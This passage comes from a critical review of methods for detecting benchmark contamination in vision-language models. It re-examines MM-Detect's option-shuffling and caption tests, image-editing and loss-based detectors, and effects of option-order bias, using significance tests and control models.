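Clean models should do at least as well on the edited pictures as on the originals, because the edited ones often show the relevant detail more clearly. On MMStar, clean Qwen2-VL rose from 62.0% to 78.2%, while a leaked copy fell from 99.0% to 56.0%. The appendix lists the same leaked scores for a copy trained on six benchmarks at once, including MMStar. A copy trained on MMStar alone also fell, from 97.2% to 49.1%.

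Park and colleagues' method flagged every leaked model in their main comparison, across both benchmarks and all the training methods. It also worked when they trained the models on paraphrased questions and when they replaced the generated images with pairs of real photographs. The drops it produced were mostly far larger than any MM-Detect produced on its planted leaks, though Park and colleagues' leaks were also heavier.

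But flagging any drop as a leak is a loose rule. The weakest detection on paraphrased data was a drop of 0.9 points, or four of 440 questions, which could easily be chance. The rule can also miss leaks when editing the pictures makes the questions much easier. Clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on the edited MMStar questions, so a leak that lowered its score there by 20 points would still leave a net gain.

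The pipeline's descriptions cost less than $1.50 per 1,000 images, and each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds on one graphics card with 40 GB of memory. Filtering takes the most work because Park and colleagues did it by hand for their main results, keeping 440 of 765 RealWorldQA questions and about a third of MMStar's. OpenAI's o3 model can do the filtering for less than $2 per 1,000 images, but on RealWorldQA it kept only 294 questions, of which 253 were also in the hand-picked set.

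The method only suits questions whose answer depends on the picture, and it is weaker on open-ended answers. When Park and colleagues had models describe pictures in their own words, it missed three of the 12 leaked copies, all three trained for a single pass. The caption slot test therefore remains useful for captions, despite its problems.

### When the model's losses are available

*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) offers another test for anyone who can obtain a model's loss on each item, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. It makes 24 altered versions of each question by masking, deleting, repeating or swapping words, and records how the loss changes. A small neural network, trained on models with and without a known leak, then estimates the probability that each item leaked. This takes about ten hours per dataset on one graphics card. *FiMMIA* reports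 that its results almost entirely agree with MM-Detect's, but by its own threshold of 10% leaked items, the two methods agree on at most seven of 12 comparisons. It found no leaked items for Qwen-VL-Chat on COCO, despite the documented overlap.

Emelyanov and colleagues also warn that many of the datasets used to evaluate such detectors are flawed, because the leaked and clean items differ in ways unrelated to the model. On one image dataset, a simple classifier scored 99.1 without using the model, on a scale where guessing scores 50, while the best published detector had scored 94.2.

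## What the tests found in twelve models

Song and colleagues ran both tests on nine open models and three proprietary ones. The open models are all fairly small: LLaVA-1.5-7B, VILA1.5-3B, Qwen-VL-Chat, Fuyu-8B, Idefics2-8B, Phi-3-Vision, Yi-VL-6B, InternVL2-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. The proprietary ones are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in versions from mid-2024. Newer models have since superseded all twelve, and there seems to be no published rerun on current models.

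Song and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread and worse in proprietary models, that training sets leak more than test sets, and that older benchmarks leak more than newer ones. The table gives the results most relevant to these conclusions. The z values come from applying McNemar's test to their published figures and are not in their paper. A z below −1.96 means the drop is significant at the 5% level.

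| Model | Benchmark | Δ | Φ | Level | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ScienceQA, training set | −5.3 | 15.3 | Severe | −4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ScienceQA, test set | −2.4 | 12.4 | Partial | −1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ScienceQA, training set | −0.6 | 6.6 | Minor | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | ScienceQA, training set | +0.1 | 2.7 | None | +0.2 |
| Idefics2 | ScienceQA, training set | −1.2 | 3.7 | Minor | −2.1 |
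| Yi-VL | MMStar | +5.2 | 9.3 | None | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | COCO | −3.7 | 23.1 | Partial | −1.8 |
| Idefics2 | NoCaps | −5.1 | 23.3 | Severe | −2.5 |
| Phi-3-Vision | Vintage | −5.7 | 14.3 | Severe | −3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Vintage | −5.3 | 28.3 | Severe | −2.3 |

One row of the full results is probably a mistake. In the 2025 preprint, VILA has the same four figures on COCO and NoCaps (a CR of 19.1, a PCR of 20.5, a Δ of +1.4 and a Φ of 13.0). Two different sets of 1,000 captions would almost never produce identical results, so someone probably copied one row over the other.

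### How much of the leakage could be chance

Testing twelve models on six samples (two from ScienceQA) gives 72 comparisons. By the published cut-offs, 31 of them show at least minor contamination. Only five of those 31 show a statistically significant drop, while four of the 72 comparisons show a significant rise. Chance alone would produce about two of each. After correcting for the 72 comparisons, only Claude's drop on the ScienceQA training set and Phi-3-Vision's on Vintage remain significant.

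The count of 31 is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because the cut-offs are so close to zero. If no model had memorised anything and the changes made no difference on average, sampling error alone would still put about 24 of the 72 comparisons past the cut-offs.

| Type of benchmark | Comparisons | Flagged | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 36 | 13 | about 15 |
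| Captions | 36 | 18 | about 9 |

The multiple-choice results therefore contain no sign of widespread leakage, although Claude's training-set result still needs an explanation. The captions show more drops than chance would produce, but the average drop is only about 1 point on each caption set, not much more than in the clean copies of LLaVA (0.9 on NoCaps and 0.6 on COCO). If back-translation makes words slightly harder for every model to guess, that would explain most of the excess. The figures for the clean copies are uncertain by about 2 points, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

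### Proprietary models, training sets and older benchmarks

On ScienceQA, the conclusion about proprietary models depends almost entirely on Claude. GPT-4o's score did not fall on either the training or test set, and Gemini's drops of 0.6 and 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

Claude's score on MMStar was also oddly low, at 36.3% against 38.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a far weaker model. The instruction to reply with only the answer may have lowered its score, or the code may have misgraded some of its replies. Such errors could also affect Δ if they were more common for some option positions than others.

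COCO provides better evidence. All three proprietary models lost between 2.2 and 3.7 points there, while the open models lost 0.6 on average. None of the three drops is significant alone, but pooling them gives a z of about −2.4. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because it treats the three models' answers to the same captions as independent. On NoCaps, the proprietary models gained slightly, while the open models lost 1.7 points on average. Song and colleagues acknowledge this reversal but still conclude that proprietary models generally show more contamination on captions.

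The evidence that training sets leak more than test sets is weaker still, although the idea is quite plausible. Eight of the twelve models had a lower Δ on the ScienceQA training set than on the test set, but a fair coin gives at least eight heads in twelve tosses about 19% of the time. Claude has the largest gap, 2.9 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Without Claude, the average Δ is +0.2 on the training set and +0.4 on the test set.

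To support their claim about older benchmarks, Song and colleagues compare the ScienceQA test set with MMStar. The average Δ is +0.1 on ScienceQA and +1.6 on MMStar, so the contrast comes mainly from scores that rose on MMStar, which the absence of a leak would not by itself explain. MMStar is also a poor example of a new benchmark because it takes its 1,500 questions from earlier benchmarks. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) lists 424 from SEEDBench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA itself.

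For captions, however, two of the three severe results are on Vintage, which Song and colleagues had included as a recent benchmark.

### False alarms from order preference

The option order test assumes that a model that has not memorized a question will do equally well on it whatever the order of the options. That assumption fails if the model tends to pick certain positions and the correct answers are unevenly spread across them.

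MM-Detect can change the accuracy of a model that picks A whenever it is unsure, even without a leak. If A is correct for 40% of the four-option questions the model is unsure about, it gets 40% of them right. MM-Detect then moves every correct answer to a different position. The model now fails wherever A was correct. In the other 60%, the correct answer has a one-in-three chance of landing on A, so the model gets 20% right overall. If A had been correct for only 10% of these questions, the model's accuracy on them would have risen from 10% to 30%.

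In general, if the favoured position is correct for a share p of the uncertain questions and each has m options, the change in success on those questions is

$$\frac{1-p}{m-1}-p=\frac{1-mp}{m-1}$$

This is zero only when p is exactly 1/m, and even a slight imbalance can cross the cut-offs. If a model is unsure about 30% of a benchmark and A is correct for 27% of those questions instead of 25%, Δ is −0.8, which counts as minor contamination. If A is correct for 29% of them, Δ is −1.6, which counts as partial contamination.

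Something like this probably happened on MMStar, where nine of the twelve models did better after the shuffle. Yi-VL gained 5.2 points, and InternVL2 and Phi-3-Vision each gained 3.2, all individually significant. Memorising the published order can't explain these gains, because it would lower the score after a shuffle. If reordering the options can add 5.2 points for reasons unrelated to a leak, it could presumably also remove the 5.3 points that Claude lost on ScienceQA. A simple check would be to record how often each model chose each letter and how often each letter was correct, then calculate the Δ that position preference alone would produce.

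*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) had already found that GPT-4 and InstructGPT were sensitive to option order on questions without pictures. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024) found that models that take images lost between 16.9% and 30.4% of their original accuracy under CircularEval. Part of that loss comes from CircularEval's stricter rule, but the paper suggests that a bias toward certain option positions is one explanation.

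Order affected all 18 models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested in May 2026, including newer ones such as Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5. On two sets of text-only questions, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer at least once over six arrangements for 9% of questions, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, for 79%. The average was 36%. On MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, the rates for two Gemini models were 29% and 35%. These rates are not comparable with Φ, which is based on only two arrangements.

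Paruchuri and colleagues did not test for leaks, so memorisation could explain some of the changes, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. Within the Qwen3.5-VL family, the rate fell from 79% at 0.8 billion parameters to 27% at 27 billion, even though larger models tend to memorise more.

A preference for a fixed position may not be the main reason answers change with the order. Paruchuri and colleagues used three AI models as judges to classify 225 items on which answers had changed this way. In some of these items, the passages, pictures or dialogue turns had been reordered instead of the options. The judges attributed 18% to fixation on a position and 59% to unstable reasoning, usually a new justification for a different answer. They often disagreed, so these percentages are rough. The difference matters for MM-Detect because unstable reasoning raises Φ but need not shift Δ, whereas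 a position preference can shift both Φ and Δ.

### What Φ measures in practice

For the twelve models, Φ depends heavily on how uncertain the model was and how many questions it initially answered correctly.

If a model's answers before and after the shuffle were unrelated, its expected Φ would be CR × (1 − PCR). Fuyu-8B scored 28.2% on MMStar before the shuffle and 27.0% after it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Those scores give an expected Φ of 20.6%. Its actual Φ was 17.7%, which was the highest of any model on MMStar but about what a model that was mostly guessing would produce.

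The largest Φ in the study, Gemini's 28.3% on Vintage, has the same problem. If Gemini's results on the two versions of each caption were independent, its scores of 46.3% and 41.0% would give a Φ of 27.3%. The closeness of the two figures is not surprising, because the caption slot test usually hides different words in the two versions.

A small Φ isn't good evidence against leakage either, because Φ can never exceed CR. VILA filled in only 1.5% of the Vintage captions correctly and had a Φ of 1.5%, so all of its roughly 15 correct answers became wrong after the captions were changed. InternVL2, the only one of the twelve with documented training on ScienceQA, had the lowest Φ on both parts of that benchmark, at 2.0% and 1.7%. Its scores of over 90% left little room for its answers to change.

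### How a baseline model exposes a false alarm

The medical audit by Xu and colleagues shows how to check a suspicious result. They tested whether models favour the published order of the questions in PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. The test flagged LLaVA-OneVision (p = 0.002), but when they then ran it on their control model, BLIP-2, they got p = 0.0016. When they put the questions in a new order unrelated to the published one, the signal disappeared for both models. They concluded that the published order itself had caused the signal, probably because PathVQA groups questions by source slide, and withdrew the flag on LLaVA-OneVision.

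Another positive result held up when compared with control models. On the medical benchmark SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while the controls BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP had 0.31 and 0.97. A leak is a much better explanation here, though not a certain one.

The choice of control also matters. InstructBLIP showed no signal on PathVQA either, so Xu and colleagues would have missed the false alarm if they had used it as the only control.

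The comparison of twelve models has no control of this kind. The closest is Fuyu-8B on MMStar. Adept released the model in October 2023, five months before MMStar appeared, so it could have trained on MMStar's source questions but not on MMStar itself. Its Δ on MMStar was −1.2, which counts as minor contamination under the cut-offs, but with a z of −0.6, the drop could easily be chance.

### Whether some leaks began in text pre-training

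Song and colleagues state in the published abstract that contamination sometimes originates in text-only pre-training. For evidence, they tested six language models that they identify as the basis of the multimodal ones on MMStar questions without the pictures. To discourage guessing, they told the models to output "I don't know" if they did not know. MMStar questions are supposed to require the picture, so they read a correct answer as a possible sign that the question had leaked.

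| Language model | Correct without the picture | Multimodal model | Its Φ on MMStar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 25.6% | LLaVA-1.5 | 11.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 13.2% | Qwen-VL-Chat | 13.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 11.0% | InternVL2 | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.7% | Idefics2 | 7.9% |
| Phi-3-small | 6.1% | Phi-3-Vision | 7.2% |
| Yi-6B | 3.4% | Yi-VL | 9.3% |

The figures in the second column are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model declined to answer. A model that declined 80% of four-option questions and guessed the rest would get about 5% right. Song and colleagues give the number of refusals only for LLaMA2-7B, which declined 238 of 1,000 questions and got 256 right, or 34% of those it attempted. Blind guessing would be expected to get 25% right, but clues in the wording of the options, or ordinary knowledge, could explain the difference.

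When Song and colleagues removed the instruction, LLaMA2-7B's score rose to 44.8%. They take this to confirm that the instruction suppresses lucky guesses, but the results don't fit that explanation. With the instruction, the model refused 238 questions and gave 192 fewer correct answers. If its other answers stayed the same, it had answered 81% of the refused questions correctly without the instruction, while guessing would get about 25% right. So the instruction must also have changed many other answers, or the marking was faulty.

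The 44.8% is suspiciously high. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which builds on LLaMA2, scored only 38.9% on MMStar with the pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMStar, also tested LLaMA2 models without pictures and found that language models scored poorly unless the prompt included worked examples. Song and colleagues do not mention using any.

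The dates also weaken the leak explanation. Meta released LLaMA2 in July 2023 and MMStar appeared in March 2024, so LLaMA2 cannot have trained on MMStar. Its training data could have included some of the source questions, but only ScienceQA and AI2D predate 2023, and they supply only 265 of the 1,500. The other four sources appeared in 2023, probably too late for most of their questions to enter LLaMA2's training data, except where they reused older material.

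Song and colleagues also argue that more contamination in the language model is associated with more leakage in the multimodal model built on it. Across the six pairs in the table, the correlation between the two percentages is about 0.4 (again, not a figure from their paper). With six pairs, the correlation would have to exceed 0.8 to be statistically significant. Because Φ rises with uncertainty, even a strong correlation would not show that leaks had carried over.

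At least two of the paper's pairings of multimodal models with language models are also wrong. The paper says VILA is also built on LLaMA2-7B and cites VILA's high Φ to support its argument. But the tested version, VILA1.5-3B, has about 3 billion parameters in total, so it can't contain a 7-billion-parameter language model. The paper also pairs Phi-3-Vision with Phi-3-small, but Phi-3-Vision has 4.2 billion parameters and can't contain a model with 7 billion.

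Some benchmark text quite likely still entered these models' pre-training data, since much of it is on the public web, but this experiment provides almost no evidence that it did. A more informative version would give each language model a second set of questions, written in the same style after its training ended, and compare its accuracy on the two sets without pictures.
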